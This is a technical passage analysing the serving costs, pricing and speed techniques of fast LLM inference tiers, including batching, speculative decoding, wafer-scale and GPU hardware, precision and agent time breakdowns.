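SemiAnalysis measures these curves on real hardware with InferenceX, an open benchmark formerly called InferenceMAX. Patel and colleagues used it to run DeepSeek R1 with 4-bit weights on B200 chips. A million output tokens cost about $0.56 to produce at 50 tokens per second for each user, and about $4 at 125 tokens per second. Raising the speed 2.5 times therefore raised the cost about seven times, a steeper rise than in the invented example. SemiAnalysis published results for another configuration in August 2026.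 Raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second, about 10 times, cut each chip's output about 30 times, from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

Costs also vary widely between machines at the same speed. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.41 on Nvidia's B300, $2.10 on the GB300 and $5.92 on the GB200, all at 200 tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Each figure is for the software available for that machine. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) argues more generally that the cost of a token depends on the batch, the cache and the hardware.

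Agents are harder to serve quickly than these tests suggest. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), the successor to the earlier benchmark, replays recorded Claude Code sessions. In its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input, and none of the chips for which SemiAnalysis lists a result could run the model at 200 tokens per second. Chips have to read more cache at each step when conversations are longer, so a cost curve measured with short prompts probably understates the cost of speed for a coding agent.

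### Serving cost and the price multiples

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their cost of serving a request, so any explanation of their prices is an inference. Goedecke, a blogger who writes about software engineering, was "pretty confident" that Anthropic's original fast mode used small batches. Patel and colleagues reached the same conclusion and pointed out that the sevenfold cost increase they reported for DeepSeek R1 was close to Anthropic's original price multiple of six.

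Patel and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek R1 is not similar to Opus 4.6, and they report that Claude Code runs on Amazon's Trainium chips rather than the B200, so the comparison is only rough. But their measurements show that smaller batches alone can raise costs by about as much as Anthropic raised its price. The sixfold price is therefore not evidence for some users' speculation that fast mode must need new hardware.

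Cost alone less easily explains why Anthropic cut the price multiple to two in May 2026 while still claiming the same speed. Under the simple rule, if tokens at 2.5 times the standard speed cost six times as much, the top speed is 2.8 times standard, but if they cost only twice as much, it is 4 times standard. Anthropic could have raised the top speed with better software or hardware. In one test by Patel and colleagues, drafting several tokens ahead cut the cost of serving DeepSeek R1 at 150 tokens per second from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. They found smaller gains in large batches, so the technique should lower the cost of fast tokens more than the cost of standard ones. That would fit Anthropic's prices, because Opus 4.8 cost the same as Opus 4.6 at standard speed.

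Fast mode may also have delivered less speed than advertised. In The Transcript Desk's *Ep. 011*, an unofficial transcript of a SemiAnalysis podcast on GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7, a host says a mode that started at about 2.5 times the standard speed had become less than twice as fast. The remark probably refers to Claude, since OpenAI was advertising only 1.5 times the standard speed then. With a top speed of 2.8 times standard, a mode running at 1.9 times would cost twice as much to serve as standard mode. A modest loss of speed could therefore account for the whole price cut, but a passing remark on a podcast is weak evidence that it happened.

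The cost is even harder to infer from the price because both companies charge the multiple on input as well as output. Small batches make output more expensive, but they don't necessarily affect input. In a setup SemiAnalysis describes, one group of machines processes the prompts for both fast and standard requests, so processing a new prompt costs the same at either speed.

This matters most for agent tasks, where customers pay mainly for input. At Claude Opus 5.5's standard prices, a call with the median token counts in *TraceLab* costs about 3.2 cents, of which output accounts for only 0.4 cents. Doubling every price adds another 3.2 cents, more than seven times what the customer pays for output at standard speed. If standard prices roughly follow costs and only output becomes more expensive to serve, doubling the price of such a call would cover Anthropic's costs even if output became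 about eight times as expensive to serve.

### Scarce capacity

A shortage of chips could also explain a high multiple, but only if the provider is short of machines set up for fast requests in particular. A general shortage can push up both prices without raising the multiple. In the invented example, a fast batch of 48 requests occupies chips that could serve 480 standard ones. If those other customers are waiting, the provider gives up the sale of 20,000 standard tokens per second to sell 5,000 fast ones, so it has to charge four times as much per token to break even, which is the same multiple as before.

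Anthropic's launch gave mixed signs of such a shortage. The API waiting list suggests there was one, though it may have been ordinary caution with an experimental product. The introductory discount suggests there was none, because a company short of fast capacity would have little reason to offer it. The later price cut and general release would fit an easing shortage and falling costs equally well.

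A lasting shortage of fast capacity also seems unlikely where providers use ordinary GPUs. SemiAnalysis points out that a provider can move GPUs between fast and standard service in software as demand changes during the day. With specialized chips, the provider fixes its fast capacity when it buys them. Scarcity therefore more plausibly explains the price of Ultrafast, which OpenAI previewed on Cerebras hardware, than the price of fast mode.

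Neither company's fast-mode price varies with the time of day. If scarcity set the price from hour to hour, fast mode would also be cheaper at quiet times, because batches shrink when few customers are active and a fast request then displaces little other work.

### Charging more to customers who value time

Some customers will pay far more than others for the same increase in speed. A programmer loses working time waiting for each answer, but slower output hardly matters for a job that runs overnight. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and tight deadlines. Selling two speeds lets a provider charge more for speed without raising the price for everyone else.

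Erdil models the value of a token to a customer as growing with its speed raised to some power. A power of 0 means the customer doesn't care about speed, and higher powers mean they care more. For 2.5 times the speed, a customer would accept six times the price if the power were about 2 or higher, and twice the price if it were about 0.76 or higher. Cutting the price multiple from six to two therefore made fast mode worth buying for many people with a much milder preference for speed, and Anthropic might have gained from the cut even if its costs had not changed.

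Erdil found that a power of about 3 best matched the speeds and prices of companies selling open models in 2024. At that power, a token that arrives 2.5 times sooner is worth almost 16 times as much. But Erdil inferred the figure from what sellers offered, not from individual customers' choices, and treated all customers as alike, so it can't show how many would pay six times the standard price.

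People in the industry talk about speed as a source of profit. SemiAnalysis writes that fast modes are proving that users will pay more for speed, and that these modes may bring higher gross margins. SambaNova, which sells chips for this market and so stands to gain from the idea, tells providers that faster service is "a tier they can price, not a cost they have to absorb."

The price lists are better evidence that the companies don't simply pass on their costs. The price of Ultrafast on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models doubles in March, and the cost of serving a request is unlikely to double on a date set months ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI also charge the same multiple for fast mode on different models, which would be a coincidence if they set prices by cost alone. Competition is a more likely reason, since OpenAI began selling its 2.5-times-speed mode at twice the standard price about two months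 after Anthropic cut its price.

Competition appears to have an even stronger effect where many companies sell the same model. In the listings Patel and colleagues collected for DeepSeek R1, the cloud company Crusoe offered about 36 tokens per second at $5.40 per million output tokens, while another, Nebius, offered about 167 at $6. Nebius customers got more than four times the speed for 11% more per output token and 48% more per input token. Part of the difference comes from precision. Nebius used 4-bit weights, which are cheaper to run than Crusoe's 8-bit weights but can make answers slightly worse. Patel and colleagues also estimated that Crusoe kept about 45% of its output price as gross margin, so even the slower service had room for a price cut.

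No rival can undercut Anthropic or OpenAI by running Claude or GPT on its own terms. Both companies can therefore charge a premium for speed well above what it costs them, or forgo the premium to win customers. Serving cost explains why they charge a premium at all and why it should rise steeply near the top speed, but it doesn't determine whether fast output is priced at two, three or six times the standard rate.

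## Drafting ahead and different chips: speed beyond smaller batches

Smaller batches alone can't explain Ultrafast, which OpenAI advertised in August at up to 14 times standard speed and has since advertised at up to 8 times. For the five models Erdil studied, the time needed to read the weights limited output to at most twice an economical serving speed. To go faster, a provider has to generate more than one token per pass or shorten each pass.

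### Drafting several tokens and checking them in one pass

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one pass of the large model. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, say four, and the large model processes them all at once, much as it reads a prompt. This gives the large model's own probabilities at each of the four positions and at the one after them. The serving software uses these probabilities to decide which drafted tokens to accept. It keeps the tokens before the first rejection and discards the rest. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, credit the method to two 2023 papers, by Leviathan and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues.

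The rule for accepting a token keeps the draft model's mistakes out of the answer. The software compares *p*, the probability that the large model gives a drafted token, with *q*, the probability that the draft model gave it. If *p* is at least *q*, the software keeps the token. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability *p* ÷ *q*. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model underrated, each weighted by its own *p* − *q*.

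Suppose that only two tokens can follow "const x = await": "fetch" and "axios", the name of a similar tool. The draft model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the large model gives them 60% and 40%. The draft model proposes "fetch" 80% of the time, and the software keeps it in three cases out of four, so "fetch" appears 60% of the time. The draft model proposes "axios" the other 20% of the time, and the software always keeps it. When the software rejects "fetch", which happens 20% of the time overall, it writes "axios" instead, bringing "axios" to 40%. Both tokens therefore appear as often as they would if the large model wrote alone.

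Every pass yields at least one token, because a rejected draft gets a replacement and a fully accepted one gets an extra token from the last position. If the software accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, a pass yields a second token with probability *a*, a third with probability *a*², and so on. With *k* drafted tokens, the expected number per pass is

1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*k* = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*).

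For *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this comes to 3.36 tokens. Doubling the draft to eight tokens raises it only to 4.33, and it stays below 5 however long the draft is, because a rejection discards every drafted token after it.

Drafting also takes time. If one pass of the draft model takes a fraction *c* of the time of a large-model pass, the speed-up is the expected number of tokens divided by (*kc* + 1). Liu and colleagues put *c* at about 12.5% for Llama 3 70B with a draft model of 1 billion weights, and at 37.5% for Qwen3-8B with a draft model of 0.6 billion. At 3.36 tokens per pass, the speed-ups are 2.2 and 1.3. In their tests on school math problems, the software accepted more of the drafts for the 8B model (81% against 75%), but that model sped up substantially less.

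Some methods draft tokens without a separate draft model. EAGLE and its successor EAGLE-3 add a small trained layer that proposes tokens from the large model's intermediate results. In multi-token prediction, the developer trains such a layer together with the model. The August release of DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes with an optional drafting module that increases the download from 1.6 to 1.7 trillion weights, according to *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*.

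The drafting method that takes the least compute, n-gram drafting, needs no draft model. The software looks for earlier text that matches the last few tokens and proposes whatever followed it there. This suits coding agents, which often rewrite a file with only a few lines changed. Where the answer repeated much of the prompt, Liu and colleagues measured speed-ups up to twice those of EAGLE and EAGLE-3. But the potential gain varied widely between requests. On code-editing requests to Llama 3 70B, copying could have yielded anywhere from 1.1 to 15 tokens per pass. If a fast tier relies on drafting, its speed will therefore depend on what the agent is writing, which may be one reason sellers advertise a maximum speed instead of a typical one.

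### Why drafting helps less on a busy server

Drafting works because, with a small batch, most of the chip's arithmetic units sit idle while the chip reads the weights. Checking four drafted tokens takes about five times the arithmetic of writing one, but the weights are still read only once. A large batch already keeps those units busy. According to *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025), drafting can at most use up the computing capacity that ordinary decoding wastes.

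Erdil estimates that an H100 has no spare arithmetic capacity once it processes about 300 tokens per pass. If each request adds four drafted tokens to its usual one, 64 requests make 320 tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same threshold as a rule of thumb, advising against relying on drafting at batches of 64 or more requests.

Measurements agree that drafting helps less as batches grow, but they differ on the batch size at which it stops helping. Liu and colleagues tested drafting on H100 chips in vLLM, a widely used serving program. With EAGLE, Llama 3.1 8B solved math problems 1.73 times as fast with one request and 1.21 times as fast with 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) also used vLLM, with a coding agent running on Qwen3-8B. EAGLE-3 made a single request more than 2.5 times as fast, but drafting was slower than ordinary decoding at batch sizes above 32.

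*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. It attributes differences in the speed-up to the model, draft method, serving software version, workload, batch size, sampling temperature, and context and answer lengths. Because two of its own studies used different software, it does not rank drafting methods across them. A provider would have to find the threshold for its own model and traffic.

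Drafts with more tokens lose more of their speed advantage in a large batch. A draft can branch into several continuations, which makes it more likely that one is right. On Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues found that a 21-token branching draft yielded 2.92 tokens per pass, compared with 2.25 for a plain three-token draft, but the software rejected over 90% of the branching draft's tokens. With one request, the branching draft ran at 1.85 times ordinary speed, against 1.65 for the plain draft. At a batch of 64, it was slower than no drafting.

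Providers don't fully control the batch size, since it depends on demand. Kong (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, estimates it with Little's Law, under which the average number of requests in progress equals their arrival rate times the average time each one takes. If ten requests arrive per second and each takes 20 seconds, 200 are in progress. As demand rises, the batch fills and drafting helps less. A provider that caps fast traffic separately, as Anthropic does, can keep the batch small and the drafts useful even at busy times.

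Using more hardware for drafting raises the limit. Normally the draft model can't start the next draft until the large model has checked the last one. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes a system that runs the draft model on its own chips and, during each check, prepares drafts for the most likely results. On Llama 3.1 70B, this was almost 5 times as fast as ordinary decoding and on average 30% faster than the best existing drafting systems, with the largest gains at small batches.

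Drafting and small batches therefore work well together, which lowers the cost of a fast mode. In the example from the previous section, a batch of 120 instead of 480 doubled both the speed and the cost per token. Suppose drafting then multiplies speed by 1.5 in the smaller batch but only by 1.2 in the larger one. The fast mode would run 2.5 times as fast as standard, and its tokens would cost 1.6 times as much to serve. Reaching the same speed with smaller batches alone would make them cost four times as much. The drafting figures are invented, but they are close to those Liu and colleagues measured. A provider could then charge twice the standard price and still earn more per token than at standard speed.

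### More chips and fewer gaps between computations

A provider can shorten each pass through the model by splitting every layer across more chips. This helps until the delay from exchanging results between chips outweighs the gain. Faster links reduce that delay. NVIDIA lists a bandwidth of 1,800 GB per second for the links in its GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs.

Splitting the model by layers, with the first few on one chip and the next few on another, makes room for a larger model. It doesn't make a single answer arrive any sooner, because each token still has to pass through every layer in turn.

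Ordinary software also leaves much of a GPU's bandwidth unused, as SemiAnalysis found with GLM-5. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs, called kernels, and its memory sits idle while one stops and the next starts. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* that two popular serving programs used at most half of an H100's bandwidth when they wrote a single answer with a model of 1 billion weights. To reduce the idle time, they merged the kernels into one. Using the full bandwidth would at least double the speed on the same chip with the same weights, but idle time is a larger share of the total in a model this small, because each kernel has so little to read.

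### Separate machines for reading and writing

If the same machines read prompts and write answers, reading a long new prompt can occupy the arithmetic units while the other requests in the batch wait for their next token. Many providers avoid this by reading prompts on one group of machines and writing answers on another. They can then choose the batch size and type of chip separately for each phase, which is useful because reading mainly needs arithmetic and writing mainly needs memory bandwidth.

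But the system then has to move the KV cache from the reading machines to the writing machines. Erdil gives a cache size of 60 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, so a 100,000-token conversation has a 6 GB cache, which takes about 0.12 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit network link. Moving the whole cache for every call would add about 10 seconds to a session of 84 model calls, the average in *TraceLab*. It would add far less if the writing machines kept the old cache and received only the cache for new tokens.

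On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA and Cerebras announced a system in which racks of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs process the prompt and Cerebras CS-3 machines generate the answer, according to Investing News Network's *Cerebras and NVIDIA Collaborate to Accelerate Agentic Inference*. The companies promised faster output and more tokens per megawatt, and planned to offer the system in Cerebras's cloud before the end of the year.

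If fast and standard requests share the machines that read prompts, that would explain why Anthropic's fast mode doesn't improve time to first token. Anthropic hasn't said whether they do.

### Fewer bits per weight

Providers can also shorten each pass by storing the weights at lower precision. A weight stored in 4 bits takes half as long to read as one stored in 8. Eight B200 chips can read 64 TB per second, and generating each GLM-5 token requires reading 21 GB of 4-bit weights. SemiAnalysis divided the first figure by the second to get its ceiling of about 3,000 tokens per second. With 8-bit weights, the chips would have to read about 42 GB per token, and the ceiling would fall to about 1,500. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can also do arithmetic directly on 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA credits this, along with faster links and memory, for a 15-fold performance gain over its older H200 on DeepSeek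 R1.

Unlike drafting and splitting, lower precision changes the model's weights. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software scales small groups of weights to make the rounding finer, then rounds each weight to the nearest value. The errors may be too small to matter, especially if the developer trained the model with rounding in mind. If the provider also uses 4-bit weights at standard speed, the rounding creates no difference between the tiers. But a fast tier that used fewer bits than the standard tier would run a slightly different model under the same name.

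### Ultrafast on wafers and on GPUs

OpenAI has served Ultrafast on two very different kinds of hardware, made by Cerebras and NVIDIA. The main public accounts come from those companies, and both benefit commercially when OpenAI succeeds with their chips. Cerebras has a contract with OpenAI worth over $10 billion, and NVIDIA has said it intends to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI.

Cerebras supplied the hardware for the August preview with GPT-5.6 Sol. It makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer of about 70 square inches, compared with just over one square inch for an H100. Er explains that each wafer holds 44 GB of memory on the chip, next to the arithmetic units. The weights stay there, so the chip never fetches them from slower external memory. Only the intermediate results for each token move from one wafer to the next.

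A large model needs many wafers. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fill at least 19 wafers at 4 bits per weight and 37 at 8 bits, not counting the memory needed for customers' conversations. Each wafer holds different layers, so a single request keeps only one wafer busy at a time. Wafers make each pass much faster, but the provider still has to run many customers' requests at once to keep the other wafers busy and the cost down.

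Er also claims that the design "scales smoothly with model size", but OpenAI's figures suggest some slowdown. The smaller GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark exceeded 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached at most 750. A larger model needs more wafers, and each token has to cross all of them, though the two models may differ in other ways that affect speed.

GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, runs Ultrafast on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, attributes the eightfold speed mainly to software. OpenAI used its own models to improve the programs that run on the chips, including the kernels. Harris doesn't give the number of GPUs per request, the batch size, the precision or the drafting method. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Climb to $237* notes that NVIDIA also didn't say whether the speed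 comes from greater efficiency or from using more chips per request, which greatly affects what Ultrafast costs OpenAI.

Artificial Analysis independently measured standard GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second before Ultrafast was available, so eight times standard would be about 430. Judging by OpenAI's figures, standard GPT-5.6 Sol appears to have run at about the same speed, so the two maximums are roughly comparable.

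| | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | August 13, 2026 (preview) | September 29, 2026 |
| Hardware | Cerebras wafers | NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs |
| Location of the weights | On the chip, in 44 GB per wafer | Mostly in separate memory beside the chip |
| Maximum claimed | 14× standard, 750 tokens per second | 8× standard, or about 430 tokens per second |
| Explanation given | No fetching of weights from outside memory | Better software for the GPUs |
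| Source of that explanation | Cerebras | NVIDIA and OpenAI |

An eightfold speedup is plausible on GPUs alone. If smaller batches tripled the speed, drafting gave 1.4 times the speedup it gives in a large batch, and better kernels doubled the speed, the combined speedup would be 8.4 times. These gains overlap in practice, and OpenAI may have combined the methods differently. SemiAnalysis considers GPUs less suited than other designs to the highest speeds, which fits the gap between 430 and 750 tokens per second.

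OpenAI may have moved the cheaper Sol line to GPUs as well. SemiAnalysis posted that GPT-6.1 Sol would run Ultrafast on NVIDIA chips instead of Cerebras hardware, according to Formosa Deportiva's copy of a CNBC report, *Cerebras stock hits post-IPO low, tumbling 20% for the week* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Cerebras was "a close partner" but did not deny the switch in the remarks quoted there. A switch would explain why the advertised maximum for Sol fell from 14 to 8 times standard speed between August and October. It would also weaken the case that a shortage of specialized chips keeps the price of Ultrafast high.

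OpenAI is also developing its own chip, Jalapeño. SemiAnalysis reports that the chip ran DeepSeek R1 at over 700 tokens per second for a single request, without drafting or separate machines for the two phases. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, but SemiAnalysis staff watched the benchmark run in the lab. Adding drafting could raise the speed further, so 750 tokens per second is unlikely to remain the maximum for long.

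### How an early outside explanation held up

In *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference* (February 2026), Goedecke attributed the speed of Anthropic's fast mode to small batches and that of Codex-Spark to Cerebras chips. OpenAI had already named Cerebras in its announcement, but the explanation for Anthropic's fast mode was a guess, which Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied.

Fast mode saves time mainly at each generation step after the first token. Goedecke had compared it to a bus that leaves as soon as one passenger boards, but accepted a reader's correction that waiting for a batch to fill would delay only the first token.

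Small batches remain a good explanation for Anthropic's fast mode, but the fact that the model is unchanged doesn't rule out other explanations. Goedecke also argued that it made small batches the most likely one, because new hardware or a new algorithm would probably have required changes to the model. But speculative decoding leaves the large model as it is, and six months later OpenAI ran the full GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware. Goedecke later added another reader's suggestion that Anthropic was drafting more aggressively, and thought it possible.

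Goedecke originally assumed that OpenAI had built a smaller model because a larger one wouldn't fit in a single wafer's 44 GB of memory, but withdrew the claim after readers pointed out that Cerebras already served GLM-4.7, with about 355 billion weights, at 1,000 tokens per second. The August preview supports the correction. The memory limit didn't require a smaller model, though OpenAI may have started with one because it was cheaper or easier to serve.

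### Whether the fast answers are as good

Anthropic and OpenAI both present their faster tiers as the same models running at a higher speed. The methods above could achieve this, but not all of them guarantee it.

Speculative decoding gives every possible answer the same probability as the large model would alone, provided that the software follows the acceptance rule exactly. A provider could gain speed by also accepting drafted tokens that score almost as well under the large model as its own choice, but the smaller model would then influence the answer. Among the other methods, only lower precision changes the intended calculation; changing the batch size, splitting the model and moving the cache between machines leave it the same.

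An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt at two speeds. Computers round each intermediate result, so a total depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies with the batch and the chips. That small difference can change which of two nearly equal tokens the model picks, and the answers diverge from there. Liu and colleagues set Llama 3.1 8B to always pick the most likely token, without drafting, and sent it the same 500 prompts at different batch sizes. The answers averaged 737 tokens at a batch size of 1, 674 at 32 and 714 at 128. The lengths showed no consistent trend, so the variation looks like noise. Getting different code from fast mode is therefore not evidence of a worse model.

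The useful test is whether a fast tier completes as many tasks as the standard tier of the same model. Er reports that Cerebras, which sells the hardware, ran GPT-5.6 Sol at both speeds on GDPval, a set of professional work tasks, and found "no quality degradation". Cerebras also reports that Sol on Ultrafast and Claude Fable 5 had comparable accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, but a comparison of two different models can't show whether Ultrafast changes Sol.

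In an outside check, SemiAnalysis confirmed that models running on OpenAI's Jalapeño chip matched their NVIDIA scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The test would catch a serious error in the chip or its software. But current models solve these problems easily, so it could miss a small loss in accuracy that affects an agent over hundreds of steps.

Diario TI advised organizations to measure answer quality and error rates themselves before adopting Ultrafast. They can run the same tasks at both speeds, but detecting a small loss of quality takes many tasks. If the standard tier completes 70% of its tasks, a conventional statistical test needs about 350 tasks per tier to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 60%, and about 8,400 per tier to detect a drop to 68%. Most customers could therefore rule out a large loss at moderate expense, but they would have to rely on the seller's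 claims to rule out a small one.

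## How much sooner an agent finishes

A speed tier shortens only the time a model spends writing, so the whole run speeds up by a smaller factor than the writing does. Harris likewise describes the benefit of Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra as less time spent generating responses between tool calls. The gain depends on how much of the run was writing before the speedup, and that share ranges from less than a tenth to nearly all.

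### Amdahl's law

Engineers estimate such gains with Amdahl's law, a general rule for jobs in which only one part gets faster. Let *f* be the share of the run that the model spends generating at standard speed, and *s* the factor by which output speed rises. Then

end-to-end speed-up = 1 ÷ (*f*/*s* + 1 − *f*).

The formula sets the length of the original run to 1. Generation time falls from *f* to *f*/*s*, and everything else still takes 1 − *f*. In a 100-minute run with *f* = 40%, the model writes for 40 minutes, and tools and other delays take 60. At 2.5 times the output speed, the writing takes 16 minutes and the whole run takes 76, making it 1.32 times as fast. If the model wrote instantly, the run would still take 60 minutes, so no speed tier could make it more than 1.67 times as fast.

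| Share of time spent generating (*f*) | 2.5× output speed | 8× | 14× | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.3× | 5.9× | 8.5× | 20× |
| 88.5% | 2.1× | 4.4× | 5.6× | 8.7× |
| 70% | 1.7× | 2.6× | 2.9× | 3.3× |
| 40% | 1.3× | 1.5× | 1.6× | 1.67× |
| 10% | 1.06× | 1.10× | 1.10× | 1.11× |

### The Cerebras test

Cerebras timed GPT-5.6 Sol at standard and Ultrafast speeds on GDPval, the professional tasks it also used to check answer quality. Er reports that Ultrafast was 5.6 times as fast from start to finish. Cerebras ran the test in Codex on July 31, 2026, with reasoning set to medium at both speeds. OpenAI advertised up to 14 times the standard output speed for Ultrafast, so the speedup for the whole task was less than half the advertised maximum.

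Rearranging Amdahl's law gives the share of time spent generating as *f* = (1 − 1/*S*) ÷ (1 − 1/*s*), where *S* is the end-to-end speed-up and *s* is the generation speed-up. For *S* = 5.6 and *s* = 14, *f* is about 88.5%. A task that took 100 minutes at standard speed would contain 88.5 minutes of generation and 11.5 minutes of everything else. On Ultrafast, generation would take about 6 minutes and the whole task about 18, most of it spent on things the tier can't speed up.

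With the same *f*, a mode with 2.5 times the output speed would finish the task in 47 minutes, or 2.1 times as fast. A mode with 8 times the output speed would take 23 minutes, or 4.4 times as fast. Going from standard speed to 2.5 times saves 53 minutes, going from 2.5 to 8 times saves another 24, and going from 8 to 14 times saves only 5 more.

These figures assume that output speed averaged 14 times standard, that the model wrote about as much at both speeds, and that nothing else got faster. If output speed averaged 10 times standard, *f* would be about 91% and an agent would finish 2.2 times as fast in the 2.5-times mode, so the estimate for fast mode hardly changes. A preview with few customers may also have had shorter queues, in which case part of the gain would come from less waiting.

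Cerebras sells the hardware and chose the test, GDPval. GDPval's tasks include legal briefs, financial models and engineering reports, on which an agent probably spends most of its time reasoning and writing, so a faster model saves much of that time. An agent that has to wait for a large program to compile would gain less. Cerebras cautions that speed improvements may vary with the workload, configuration, date and model.

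Cerebras also timed Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long. But Sol ran in Codex and Fable 5 in Claude Code, and the two models may have written very different amounts of text, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of a speed tier.

### Time breakdowns for coding agents

In ordinary coding work, the model's share of the time can be much lower than in the Cerebras test. The requests in *TraceLab* took 2,783 hours, excluding the time between an answer and the user's next message. The model accounted for 41.0% of those hours and tools for 59.8%, with a slight overlap. If the model spent all its time writing, producing output 2.5 times as fast would make this work about 1.3 times as fast.

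The median time per request was 28.8 seconds for the model and 0.3 seconds for tools. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of tool time. Faster model responses would therefore noticeably shorten most requests but do little for the few with long-running commands, which account for most of the total time.

The tool figure also includes time that a speed tier could shorten. When an agent hands part of a job to a second agent, *TraceLab* counts the second agent's whole run as a tool call, although much of that run may be model time. The figure includes people's time too, such as time spent answering the agent's questions or approving its commands.

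The model's 41% also includes the wait before it starts writing. For Codex, *TraceLab* estimates that the first token took about 3.1 seconds at each step and that the model then wrote about 61 tokens per second. The median Codex output of 184 tokens takes 3 seconds to write, so the wait is about half of the call. Raising only the output speed by 2.5 times cuts the call from 6.1 seconds to 4.3, making it 1.4 times as fast. Even instant writing would make the call slightly less than twice as fast. With the 2.5-times speedup, a 939-token output, which is longer than about nine in ten outputs, would arrive twice as fast.

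In benchmarks, the model tends to account for a larger share of the time an agent takes. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open models on five sets of tasks. The model accounted for 71 to 98% of the time. With every conversation cached, the model spent at least 91% of its time generating output.

*Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three harnesses on coding, terminal and research tasks. Tools took 13 to 48% of the time, and the harness took up to 9%. As in *TraceLab*, a few tool calls took far longer than the rest.

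The type of work probably explains much of the difference between *TraceLab* and the benchmarks. The *TraceLab* developers used agents to build and evaluate computer systems, and some of their commands ran for hours. Benchmark tasks are smaller and self-contained. Someone who mostly edits web pages may get a speed-up closer to the benchmark figures.

Preparing the agent's workspace can also take a large part of the time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) timed 144 coding tasks run in containers, which are isolated software environments. Starting the container took 31 to 48% of the time, and the model took 40 to 45%. Excluding start-up, tools took an average of 20% of the time with one model and 35% with the other, and running tests took up the largest share of the time spent on shell commands. A developer who keeps a session open waits for start-up only once, and so gains more from a fast model than a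 service that launches a new container for every task.

### Web research and computer use

Agents that search the web often wait for other companies' servers. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) ran agents with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found that web services took 49% of the time on search tasks and local processing took another 10.5%. The model took the remaining time, about 40%, as in the slow-tool case above. When the agent answered questions from a local copy of Wikipedia, retrieving the passages took 62% of the time.

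Web delays are also uneven. *SPORK* (2026) reports that tools took 37% of the time on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts. The median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. A faster model may therefore shorten web research noticeably on some questions and hardly at all on others.

Measurements of where an agent's time goes disagree most for computer-use agents, which click and type in ordinary programs and check the result in screenshots. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that planning and reflection, both done by models, took 76 to 96% of Agent S2's time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* found that the virtual desktop took over 70% of another agent's time.

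Differences in the speed of the model calls could account for part of this. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard software takes 2 to 3 seconds to carry out an action and return a new screenshot. That delay would matter little for Agent S3, which spent about 22 seconds per turn on generation and reflection in *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026). But *UI-Mate* (2026), using a model tuned for speed, measured a median step of 3.03 seconds, including 2.11 seconds for the model call. A delay of 2 to 3 seconds would take about as long as that call. A speed tier also makes the delay a larger share of each step, because it shortens generation but not the delay.

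Agents that run on a user's own device also spend noticeable time reading screenshots. In *PastForward* (2026), an average step took 2.62 seconds to read the input, 5.95 to write, and 2.52 to act and wait for the screen. Writing 2.5 times as fast would make the whole step only 1.5 times as fast.

The table shows how much sooner, at most, an agent could finish with faster responses in each case. These limits assume that the model's whole response is instant, including the wait for the first token, so the real limit for faster output alone is lower.

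| Work | Source | Model's share of time | Other time | Limit with instant responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' coding requests | *TraceLab* | 41% | Tools 60% | 1.7× |
| Coding tasks in containers | *AgentCgroup* | 40–45% | Start-up 31–48%, tools 13–24% | 1.7–1.8× |
| Five benchmarks in Claude Code | Yuan and colleagues | 71–98% | Tools 2–29% | 3.4–50× |
| Web search | Choi and colleagues | About 40% | Web services 49%, local processing 10.5% | 1.7× |
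| Hard web research | *SPORK* | About 63% | Tools 37% | 2.7× |
| Computer use, tuned model | *UI-Mate* | 70% | Actions, screen and other delays 30% | 3.3× |
| Computer use on a device | *PastForward* | 77% | Actions and screen 23% | 4.4× |
| Computer use, virtual desktop | *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* | Under 30% | Desktop over 70% | 1.4× |
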